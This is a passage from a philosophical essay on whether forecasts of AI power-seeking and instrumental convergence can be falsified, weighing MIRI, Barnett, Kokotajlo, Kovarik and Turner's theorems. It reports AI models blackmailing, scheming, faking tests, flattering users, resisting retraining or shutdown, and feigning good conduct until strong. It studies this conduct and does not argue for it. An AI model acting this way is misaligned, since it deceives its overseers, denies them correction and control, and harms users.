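Yudkowsky and Soares risk this mistake elsewhere on the website. Some of Anthropic's Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they write that this "isn't strong evidence" that the models care about harmlessness, because many brittle substitutes for harmlessness would also lead a model to resist. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may not be 95 percent nice. Both remarks may be correct, but resisting harmful retraining is good conduct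 under pressure, and they don't say how far it should lower anyone's confidence in alien drives. Barnett and his co-founders don't use this example, though it would have supported their case better than the cookies, because nobody can answer it by pointing to training for ordinary conversation. It fits the complaint that a theory's holders explain away every failure. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that complaint by giving their probabilities before the next experiment.

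### Six cases of misconduct

The book's website lists six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares take to support their theory:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes.
- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose, "or at least acted out" choosing, to let a person die rather than undergo an update.
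- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests.
- Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

They write that the cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts" and are hard to square with the view that nice AIs are easy to make. Barnett and his co-founders reply that every item is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people cheat, flatter and blackmail. They think the list better supports a theory of "human drives", and they add that the behaviour is rare. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the same premise of the book and gives a reason to expect human-like drives. Models first learn from a vast amount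 of human writing, so they probably acquire something close to human concepts of honesty and harm early on.

Yudkowsky and Soares compared their theory, that AIs have alien drives, with the weaker of its two rivals, the view that niceness is easy. The six cases count against that view, but they do little to show whether AIs have alien or human drives, since both theories lead us to expect misconduct. In Popper's terms, the prediction was not risky enough, because someone who thinks AIs have human drives would have made it too.

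S.K. offers more discriminating evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online, which S.K. calls an alien drive that nobody can easily explain. Yudkowsky and Soares list comparable oddities that S.K. doesn't discuss. Models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish, and one Claude model repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. also defends the Grok case. Barnett and his co-founders had dismissed alien behaviour under jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model break its rules), arguing that nobody should expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to derail it. According to S.K., Grok's outburst followed an ordinary instruction from an xAI employee not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If S.K. is right about the prompt, the jailbreak objection doesn't apply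 to Grok.

These replies weaken the claim that all the evidence is human, but nobody had said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien. An obsession with spirals could pass for human too, since people have founded cults on slighter grounds, and a model trained on human writing will seldom do anything without a human precedent. "Human drives" is therefore about as elastic a term as "alien drives", and the complaint of vagueness is justified against Barnett and his co-founders as well as their opponents.

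A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called the whole question a red herring, because people's preferences differ too and one superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. Another reader answered that this was a new argument, not Yudkowsky and Soares's, and would need its own defence. That is correct, so the first reader's point doesn't defend the book's argument. But the new argument is closer to instrumental convergence, which concerns agents with many different final goals, including human ones.

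### Compatible after every surprise

Barnett and his co-founders also criticise how Yudkowsky and Soares have behaved over the years. According to the essay, the two were writing about AI long before LLMs existed, but did not foresee such models or predict that systems with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. When evidence seemed to go against their theories, they said the theories had always been compatible with it. Barnett had already made this complaint in a 2024 exchange about MIRI's predictions.

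It matters whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or whether those claims were always loose enough to fit anything, though the essay treats the difference as unimportant. If they reinterpreted the claims, the original versions had content and failed, so readers can reject them. If the claims were always loose, there was nothing to refute, and the remedy is to ask for definitions. To show that someone has reinterpreted a prediction, a critic has to set the old statement beside the later reading. The essay never does this, so its complaint about their conduct may be true, but it doesn't establish it.

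S.K. replied that nobody knows a utility function that people could safely give to a powerful AI. That restates the worry without addressing the question of conduct. A more relevant defence would be that MIRI predicted the failures we now see in language models. One commenter disputed that defence with examples from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In 2004, researchers described a Lego robot that earned its reward by driving back and forth along one stretch of track. So systems were collecting reward without doing the task before most of MIRI's work on the subject. MIRI therefore can't take credit for the discovery. A forecast doesn't lose its content because other people made it first, but the success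 of this one cannot favour MIRI's theory over the ordinary expectations of the field.

Two of the essay's criticisms seem to conflict. It claims that the theory most naturally predicts murderous plots, which nobody has found, and also that the theory never makes clear predictions. If today's chatbots have refuted the theory, it was falsifiable. The criticisms are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares made the prediction and reinterpreted it after it failed, as Popper thought Marx's followers had done. S.K.'s answer about models too weak to profit from a plot rebuts this charge, unless someone can show that Yudkowsky and Soares once expected weak models to plot anyway.

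The founders end by comparing the book's method to theology, objecting that it describes beings that don't exist, relies on long chains of reasoning, and explains its concepts through parables. The first objection is again the problem of waiting, and the parables are a fair example of vagueness. S.K. answers that anyone who rejects the book must show either that such powerful beings are impossible or that people can make them safe by testing weaker ones. S.K. gives no argument for putting the burden of proof on the sceptic, but does name one finding that would count against the book, namely safety methods that keep working as systems grow more capable.

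### What carries over to instrumental convergence

Whether an AI's drives would be human or alien does not settle whether it would seek power, since an AI with entirely human ambitions would also need to keep running to achieve them. The essay's argument that training is more precise than evolution does not settle this either. Barnett and his co-founders say that natural selection acts only on genes, while developers adjust every connection in a neural network, so what a system learns to want should be fairly predictable. If they are right, the book is wrong about final goals, but an AI that wanted exactly what its makers intended could still find money and computing power useful.

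The complaint about forecasts that cover only superintelligence applies fully to the strong version but not to the weak version. When a defender answers a negative result by saying that the agent wasn't capable enough, the complaint also applies to the prediction that capable agents will seek power.

The cookies argument carries over best, in a form that Barnett and his co-founders only touch on when they imagine AI systems everywhere hiding their motives as part of a long-term plan. An agent that needs to survive has reason to resist shutdown if it expects to win, and to comply cheerfully if it expects to lose. A forecaster can therefore explain both resistance and obedience by the same goal. The forecast still rules out some combinations, such as an agent that has a long-term goal and could escape easily and unnoticed, but stays put. But testing it requires establishing the agent's goal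 and opportunities without inferring them from what it did. Otherwise the forecaster, like Popper's Adlerian, can explain any behaviour by the same motive.

Claude's resistance to harmful retraining bears differently on the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares discount it as evidence of good values, though Barnett's side could reasonably count it as such. Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on whether the values are good. Bostrom expected agents to preserve their final goals whatever those goals were, so the resistance supports him either way, provided the model was protecting a goal and not imitating a character who would protect it.

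### Other published versions of the charge

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broadest version of this charge. In *Why They Disagree*'s (2025) reconstruction, he argues that claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are "unfalsifiable religious speculation", and that claims about AI destroying humanity are of this kind. He adds that the arguments contradict themselves, since they imagine an AI able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. Andreessen assumes that the forecasts are compatible with any behaviour, and does not show this for any particular forecast. His second objection also conflicts with the first, because Popper put unfalsifiable and self-contradictory statements at opposite ends of his scale of falsifiability, so a single statement cannot be both.

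Among academic critics, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come closer to the subject of power. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they trace worries about this risk to the idea of "power-seeking intelligence(s)" taking control of infrastructure or of humanity. They write that the hypotheses lack "verifiability or falsifiability", and that one can judge such futures only as more or less plausible, because there are too many possible futures to reduce to a manageable set of scenarios. This objection combines the complaint about waiting with the one about vagueness. They make it when describing their method, before they discuss the papers, so it is a starting assumption, not a finding of the review.

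The review does document real vagueness. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, which outsiders cannot observe, and one author expects AI to develop motives once it is aware of its own mortality. That is a forecast of self-preservation, but it isn't instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged without fearing death, because it could not play chess once switched off. The complaint therefore applies to a different theory that makes a similar prediction.

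In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that predictions of the singularity are too vague ever to be shown wrong. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improvement escapes human control, and he says nobody has set out criteria for recognising it. He is not writing about power-seeking, but the same objection applies to forecasts that leave "power" undefined.

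Critics who discuss instrumental convergence by name tend to make a narrower claim. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not established the strong version, an objection that presupposes the strong version makes a definite claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have "limited predictive utility", because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Hayek admitted the same weakness in his own theories, which had some empirical content but not much.

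*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that an AI that builds stadiums will look goal-directed, but that this doesn't mean it must either have exactly the right stadium-building goal or cause a disaster through instrumental convergence. Competence at long projects is evidence of some kind of planning, but it favours the dangerous kind only if a safe planner would have been less likely to finish the stadium.

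The objection that instrumental convergence rules nothing out applies most directly to some defenders' view that it is a fact about the space of possible plans and needs no theory of how AI systems think. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* replies to these defenders, and its central point is that nobody can predict bad outcomes without taking a position on how an AI will select its plans. If most plans for reaching most goals involve gaining power, it doesn't follow that any particular system will choose one of them. A defender who doesn't say how the system chooses has made a claim only about plans, so no behaviour could contradict it.

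*Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay published by Human Progress, discusses instrumental convergence and argues that we should not expect AI systems to develop instincts for self-preservation unless we let them evolve by blind natural selection. Researchers could test this rival forecast against power-seeking forecasts if they could tell an instinct from a calculation. A model that resists shutdown in every situation, even when it has nothing left to do, would look more like it has an instinct. One that resists only while a task is unfinished would fit Omohundro's account without contradicting the essay's forecast.

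## The case that power-seeking forecasts do forbid something

Defenders of power-seeking forecasts have several general replies to the charge that these forecasts are unfalsifiable. The replies do not depend on any particular experiment, but each faces a serious objection.

### Silence about weak systems

Power-seeking forecasts are about sufficiently capable agents, so only a capable agent that did not seek power could falsify them. A chatbot that could not run for a day without its operators doesn't meet that condition. Similarly, if an engineer forecasts that a rope will snap under more than 500 kilograms, her forecast is still falsifiable after the rope holds 50. It would be false if the rope held 600 kilograms, but nobody has hung that weight yet.

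One defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the same point with an example from before telescopes. Someone who proposed a strange but true idea about the planets then could not have offered good evidence for it. That would not have counted against the idea, because the idea gave no reason to expect evidence yet. The defender agreed that critics could fairly reject an argument for doom that had predicted every AI of Claude's size would be obviously sociopathic.

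But the engineer named a weight. If she had said only that the rope would snap under a heavy enough load, she could have dismissed every load it held as too light. The claim that there is some level of capability above which agents seek power has the same defect, since no record of obedient agents, however long, contradicts it. Popper used the term "purely existential" for claims that something exists at some unspecified place, and he classed them as unfalsifiable.

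A forecaster can repair the defect without knowing the threshold if she spreads her confidence over the possible thresholds in advance. Suppose that researchers agree on a scale of capability with eight levels. She gives a probability of 0.8 to power-seeking setting in at one of them, with each level equally likely, and 0.2 to its never setting in. That puts 0.1 on each level. If agents at levels 1 to 4 have good opportunities to seek power and don't, half of her possible thresholds have gone, and her confidence that there is a threshold must fall to

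$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Her confidence must fall to one half after level 6 and to zero after level 8. If she still says 0.8 after level 6, she has moved the threshold. She could have put nearly all her confidence on level 8 from the start and lost little of it until late. But then power-seeking at level 3 would surprise her as much as anyone else, and she couldn't claim to have predicted it. Defenders do claim such successes. Barnett and colleagues report that Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail by a version of Claude among the cases their theory predicts. Anyone who treats such misconduct as a success for the forecast has placed some confidence on the low levels, and has to give some of it up when models at those levels behave well.

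Yudkowsky and Soares describe a threshold at which an AI could kill everyone and resist attempts to change its goals. Barnett and colleagues question why that threshold would be sharp, since they expect AI systems to grow stronger by stages, as generations of genetically enhanced people would. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection with an analogy to captive dragons. They argue that it matters little how slowly the dragons grow, because once mature they will "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that we can't learn anything about the speed of growth from animals that don't exist.

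The dragons illustrate a definite claim, that a half-grown dragon that foresees its own maturity has reason to behave until then. If AI agents reason like this, good conduct at level 6 no longer rules anything out, and the calculation above stops working. It still works for agents that cannot foresee their own future strength or cannot keep up a pretence. A defender who relies on the dragons should therefore give a second number, the level at which she expects agents to begin pretending.

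### Rivals that agree until it is too late

In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, whose objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. In a comment, Barnett praised the post's candour but disputed its premise. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at less than 20 percent, while he understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 percent this century unless the world paused development. He complained that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions" about what will happen before doom, which he said made their theories appear unfalsifiable. He argued that anyone whose model of the world supports such sweeping claims should be able to use it to predict something new that can be checked before doom.

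Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked whether Barnett would say the same of him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. After the two later talked in person, Kokotajlo posted his position. He called falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation", meaning that it holds between two theories, equally in both directions. He argued that calling theory X unfalsifiable can only be shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, in which case Y is just as unfalsifiable. On this view, Barnett should have said that MIRI's theories and the optimistic ones agree until it is basically too late, which is unfortunate for everybody but doesn't count against either.

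Martin Randall, another commenter, answered that falsifiability is not symmetric. In his first example, theory X is that Jesus will come again, and theory Y is that he will not. If he comes tomorrow, Y is false, but if he doesn't, neither theory is falsified, so only Y can be falsified in a finite time. In his second example, three theories share a line of reasoning about the colour of the sky, but X concludes that it is green, Y that it is not green, and Z that it could be either. Looking at the sky will falsify X or Y, but no observation can falsify Z.

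Kokotajlo replied that X presumably gives some probability to a second coming tomorrow, while Y gives almost none, so each uneventful day is slight evidence against X, and this evidence adds up. That is correct for anyone who assigns a probability to tomorrow, but the statement "he will come again" doesn't supply one, just as "some level of capability" doesn't supply a threshold. In the sky example, he pointed out that people always weigh a vague theory against some rival. Suppose Z gives green and not-green a probability of one half each, while a rival says the sky is certainly blue. A blue sky then doesn't refute Z, but it favours the rival by two to one because Z is vaguer.

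As Randall said, Barnett and Kokotajlo were using the word for different things. Barnett meant it in Popper's sense, and in that sense Randall's examples are decisive. Kokotajlo used it to refer to whether the evidence people expect to see could move them from one theory towards the other. That relation is symmetric, because if an observation is equally probable on X and on Y, the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever theory comes first.

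Kokotajlo's sense is more useful for deciding what to believe. It rules out inferring that the forecasts are false because they have not been tested against optimism, but it doesn't justify high confidence in them. If near-term evidence doesn't separate the two views, nobody at MIRI can have got above 80 percent by watching it, and Barnett can't have got below 20 percent that way either. Barnett said that he relied on the past record of new technologies, which is some evidence, though people can dispute how closely AI resembles earlier inventions. Another commenter argued that MIRI's staff seemed to have grown more confident over the years, and that if observations had caused this, different observations would have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable all along. A defender replied that a mathematician can learn a theorem without observing anything. That is a fair answer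 about theorems, because others can check a proof line by line, but Barnett's complaint was that MIRI's case relies on analogy and metaphor, which no one can check in the same way.

Kokotajlo also thought that MIRI deserved credit for earlier disagreements. In his telling, MIRI said human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, while everyone else said it wasn't coming and would be harmless if it did. Everyone else later accepted that it was coming, but still thought it would be harmless and began to call MIRI unfalsifiable. MIRI's forecasts could be tested against those of people who expected no such AI, and they did better. But others, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had also expected powerful AI, so this success doesn't favour MIRI's claim that it would kill everyone. Randall went back to MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, and found predictions in it, such as that an AI can earn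 money or be charismatic. He wrote that they had aged very well but were unfalsifiable, because a version of Claude with no charisma would not have contradicted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

If the rival views agreed completely about the near future, their holders would have trouble finding anything to bet on, and they have had trouble. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quoted and replied to a complaint from someone who had tried and failed to arrange a bet with Soares. According to the complaint, a long series of debates between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had produced little more than a bet on how soon AI would solve a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Real agreement about the near term would explain this, but so would reluctance on either side to commit to predictions. Kokotajlo thought talk about falsifiability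 should target that reluctance. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid any prediction that their listeners don't already share, and he judged MIRI better on this than the average intellectual, though not the best.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* illustrates the symmetry with Bernie Bankman, a financier running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. He has so far paid his investors on time, and his defender cites this record and dismisses talk of greed as unobservable theory. A character called the Epistemologist answers that both sides agree about the payments, and that "he is honest" is also a theory about something unobserved. The Epistemologist is right, and can also foresee a collapse without naming its date. But we suspect Bankman because we know how earlier Ponzi schemes ended, and an auditor could settle the matter before the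 collapse by opening the books. Anyone who uses the story to defend a forecast about AI needs something that corresponds to the earlier schemes or to the audit.

### Untestable in practice

Popper never said that an unfalsifiable claim is false, and Kokotajlo complained about critics who reason as if he had. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher of science John Norton compares falsifiability to a threshing tool that people expect to separate good proposals from bad in one pass. He thinks evidence supports theories in ways that are too complicated for that. For power-seeking forecasts, it matters more whether a claim is untestable in principle or only in practice, because a claim that people cannot test yet may still be informative and true.

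The AI researcher Vojtech Kovarik asked readers of LessWrong for theories that are correct but that people in another time or place could not have tested. His own best example was gravity for people who have always lived in an underground bunker. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's law would seem stranger and more complicated to them than "things fall down". A reader pointed out that the people in the bunker could repeat Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, which measured the pull of lead balls on one another in a closed room. Kovarik conceded that this damaged his case. Both sides of the debate can learn from this, since a test that seemed impossible needed only a sensitive enough balance. Distant galaxies held up better as an example. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried them out of sight, and astronomers living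 then will have no way to find out that they exist.

Kovarik wanted the examples because he believes one claim about AI is in this position. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a far stronger version, in which almost any goal someone could specify would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true, but ask what a formal model would need to contain before we could learn anything from it about the arguments for the claim. They suggest that the dynamics behind the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods.

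Kovarik gave the reason at more length in the online discussion. Researchers can prove things about, or run experiments in, only simple environments, such as toy worlds in which an agent moves about on a grid of squares. In such worlds it is easy to find a goal that is safe to pursue to the extreme:

- The toy world may contain no people, or people who cannot die.
- It may contain no resources, so that the agent has no convergent instrumental goals.
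- A simple formula may detect that people have died, and the designer can attach a huge penalty to it.
- Only a few actions may be able to kill anyone, and the designer can penalise those.
- A simple rule, such as a ban on crossing a certain line, may limit everything the agent can affect.

The law is therefore false in every toy world where anyone could check it, even if it is true in the real world. An environment without these loopholes would be too complicated to analyse, and no present AI could pursue a goal in it well enough to test the law.

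He also showed that the claim has content by describing a world in which it would be false. Suppose people had settled distant parts of the universe before anyone built a powerful AI, and some settlements were already too far away for even light from Earth to reach. A short argument from physics would then prove that no AI built on Earth could make humanity extinct, whatever its goal.

All this explains why evidence is missing but is not itself evidence, as Kovarik accepts. He thinks the lack of a test shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in the risk, but he doesn't think it should raise it either. The extinction law is only one of three premises in his simplified argument. The other two are that some important future AI systems will behave as if they pursue goals, and that progress could jump from an AI that pursues its goal badly to one that pursues it very well and treats people as part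 of its surroundings. He considers a strong opinion for or against either of these unjustified.

The sharpest form of the objection came from a reader of Kovarik's question, who wrote that a claim untestable in practice should arouse suspicion only when it is "made with high confidence". Kovarik agreed. The same reader defended the forecasts' lack of detail, arguing that predictions of AI disaster rest on our not understanding how things will work. These two remarks are hard to reconcile with a probability of disaster above 80 percent. Someone who doesn't understand a process should allow for many outcomes, and she can be confident of disaster only if she thinks nearly all of them are disastrous. That assumption is the extinction law, for which Kovarik offers thought experiments but no test.

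### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Barnett reports that Yudkowsky answers the demand for earlier predictions by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. MIRI usually illustrates this with chess. No human can foresee the moves of the chess program Stockfish, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but we can still be sure that it will beat us. This prediction rules out a loss for Stockfish without specifying any of its moves, and it is the kind of pattern prediction that Hayek defended.

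Barnett called the reply a cop-out that reverses the usual order in forecasting. His opponents had good counterexamples. A chemist can often say what a reaction will leave in the flask without being able to observe the unstable compounds that form on the way. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60}\approx 9\times10^{-19}.$$

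So people can predict some endpoints far better than the paths to them. Barnett answered that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a reaction to reach equilibrium, and that he had seen no comparable reasons to expect an equilibrium after powerful AI arrives, let alone one in which everybody is dead.

The atom example also supports his argument in a way he didn't mention. The theory doesn't predict the minute in which one atom will decay, but it implies that about half of a large batch will have decayed after the first minute, and a physicist who doubted the forecast for the hour could check that. Another participant in the 2024 discussion argued more generally that a theory about a late event need not predict everything about earlier times, but nearly always predicts something. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it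 will appear next month, even if she doesn't know its colour. The epidemiologists who foresaw millions of Covid infections in five months also had a figure for the second month.

The chess forecast has the same support behind it. Chess players have ratings, which officials calculate from games already played. In the standard system, a player whose rating is D points higher than her opponent's can expect an average score per game of

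$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. With a lead of 800 points this comes to 0.99. Anyone can compute the figure before the match starts, and a run of losses by the favourite would show that something was wrong. Nobody has such a rating for an AI system against humanity. If a system's victory is the only sign that it was strong enough to win, the forecast is back with the engineer and her heavy enough load.

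Barnett raised further doubts about the comparison. He asked why creating a powerful AI should be a game that one side must lose, and why all people should be one player and all AI systems the other. He also asked whether the AI wants to win, and what winning means, since it could mean having more resources than people do or killing everyone, with very different results for the losers.

The answer to his last question determines whether the prediction excludes anything. In chess the rules define a win, and spectators agree when they have seen one. If "winning" for an AI means getting whatever it wants, then an AI that cures a few diseases, returns its computers to their owners and switches itself off has also won, provided that is what it wanted. The forecast then excludes nothing that we could recognise without first knowing the AI's goal. If winning instead means that people can no longer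 switch the system off or recover the resources it controls, then a far more capable AI that people can still overrule would clearly falsify the forecast.

With this second meaning, though, the analogy supports less. Stockfish beats us because its designers built it to play against us. We can infer from its strength who will win a conflict, but not that there will be one. Instrumental convergence was supposed to establish that an AI with some goal of its own will come into conflict with people over power, and the chess example assumes this. The objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent agent may find plans no person would think of, because he meant it to apply to the agent's choice of means once it has a reason to want power.

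### When the decisive test is the disaster

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI explained why it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It thinks that nobody can really demonstrate the abilities that worry it most, and that by the time someone could, the warning would come too late. If the strong version of the forecast is true, the observation that would prove it is the loss of human control, and perhaps nobody would be left to record it. But if someone built a superintelligence and it left people alive and in charge, everyone could see that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" was false. The forecast therefore has a potential falsifier, though testing it would mean running the experiment that MIRI wants nobody ever to run.

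This is a good excuse for lacking decisive evidence, and a reason to think about precautions before that evidence arrives. One participant in these discussions argued that thinking the chance of catastrophe is at least 5 percent, or having no idea what it is, is enough reason to want to slow AI down, while anyone who claims 90 percent takes on the burden of proof. Barnett disagreed about the policy even at his own estimate of the risk. He expected large benefits from AI, including much lower mortality for people now alive, and he thought a pause would delay those benefits and barely reduce the danger. They disagree about whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and neither side needs to falsify a theory to argue about that.

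The excuse does not cover the parts of the forecast that people could test on a smaller scale. Nobody has fought a war with thousands of nuclear weapons, but we can predict that one would kill an enormous number of people because we know what a single bomb does to a city. A defender of the strong version needs comparable small-scale evidence. Some defenders expect the warning signs to come too late for people to act on them. That may be so, but it is a further forecast that needs its own support. Without it, we would expect less capable agents to make smaller attempts to gain power. MIRI itself welcomes other groups' efforts to demonstrate "intermediate or precursor capabilities". Such demonstrations show what a system is able to do. The second claim, that a capable agent will seek power, also needs evidence about what a system does when it has the ability and the opportunity. People who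 design a demonstration to alarm policymakers are unlikely to record the times the system declined to seek power.

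## The case that only the weak version is established

Several philosophers argue that power-seeking forecasts do rule some things out, but that nobody has given good grounds for believing these forecasts. They accept the weak version of instrumental convergence, that power is useful for many final goals, but they consider it close to a theorem and think it rules out almost nothing about any particular AI system. They think the strong version does rule something out, but that nobody has shown it is likely to be true. If they are right, critics who call instrumental convergence unfalsifiable and defenders who call it proven may both be describing the weak version.

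### Power as average attainable value

The mathematics behind the weak version comes mostly from Alexander Turner. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) models an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with a rule for how each available action leads from one state to the next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, so a reward t steps ahead is worth $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

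They understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in four steps:

1. Choose a state s and a reward function R, and find the largest discounted total that an agent starting in s could collect. Call it $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.
2. Subtract R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it.
3. Multiply by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.
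4. Average the result over a whole distribution of reward functions.

In one line,

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave it, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in the one it prefers, gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three such states, the average is 3/4. More options give more power, even though every state has the same average reward.

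### What "most goals" means

This average depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and his co-authors wanted a result that holds for any starting distribution, and they got it by counting permutations. A permutation of a reward function keeps the same numbers but assigns them to different states.

An agent that can end up in one of four states, including shutdown, might value them at 10, 5, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another state gets it in the remaining 18. The count is the same for any four different numbers, so for any goal of this kind, most of its permutations make it best to avoid shutdown.

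The general proof works by pairing goals. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors, and relabelling some states would turn the set of options behind the smaller door into part of the set behind the larger one. If a goal favours the smaller door, swapping the rewards of its options with those of their counterparts behind the larger door gives a goal that favours the larger door. Different goals have different partners, so goals that favour the smaller door can't outnumber those that favour the larger one. In many models shutdown is a single state with no exit, while an agent that stays on can settle in many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over an endless future will tend to avoid shutdown, meaning that avoiding it is best for most permutations of any goal.

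The result isn't true by definition. In a small constructed environment, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. For two thirds of randomly drawn goals, the route to the less powerful state is better, because reaching the more powerful state takes a detour.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that agents act optimally with a weaker one, since trained AI systems rarely do. An agent's way of deciding only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that whenever its settings lead it to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging those settings can lead it to the larger set. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the possible endings are an apple, a cherry or death by a ghost. For every goal that makes death best, swapping death's reward with the apple's gives a goal that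 favours survival, and so does swapping it with the cherry's. At least twice as many goals therefore favour survival as favour death. The theorem also covers an agent that picks an ending at random, but not one that always heads for the ghost whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that better training makes agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can reach more of the game, so changing its rewards changes where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that current agents pose little danger because they can't yet learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

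In the same game, whether agents tend to survive depends on whether one counts actions or final outcomes. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down the ladder kept the player alive. An agent whose settings picked the action would usually pick one of the other four and die. An agent whose settings picked the final outcome would tend to survive, because most outcomes can be reached only by climbing down.

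### The assumption that does the predicting

The agent discussed earlier has four possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, ignoring ties, so avoiding shutdown is best for 75 percent of goals. But an AI system gets its goals from training, which need not resemble independent draws. If 90 percent of the goals that training produces rank shutdown highest, avoiding shutdown is best for only 10 percent.

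The theorem is true in both cases. Each goal that ranks shutdown highest still has 18 permutations that favour something else, but training seldom produces them. No record of agents that accept shutdown could contradict the theorem, and the theorem gives no probability that the next agent will accept it. All the empirical content comes from assumptions about goals. For example, adding the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every permutation of a goal gives a forecast that could fail. Under that assumption, the chance that at least 18 of 20 independently trained agents would rank shutdown highest is about two in a billion, so such a result would be reason enough to reject the assumption.

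Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also thought it might be hard to specify goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

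### Why the argument from power-seeking needs more

Carlsmith's argument ends with humanity as a whole losing control, so it requires agents that seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad asks whether the theorem can show that agents would do this, and raises three objections.

The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown doesn't show that agents will try to take over, even though an agent trying to take over would certainly resist shutdown. Turner and his co-authors connect the two with a conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent may value keeping its options open, as people do, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

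Thorstad then supposes that developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and once inside it does nothing except, say, count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the agent can reach only three others, the counting argument implies that Dreamland contains the best outcome for 97 percent of goals. A defender might accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or she might say that a sophisticated agent would hardly care which sheep it was counting, so the 97 states should count as one. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but it abandons the counting argument, because the prediction would then depend on which outcomes the agent values differently rather than on how many there are.

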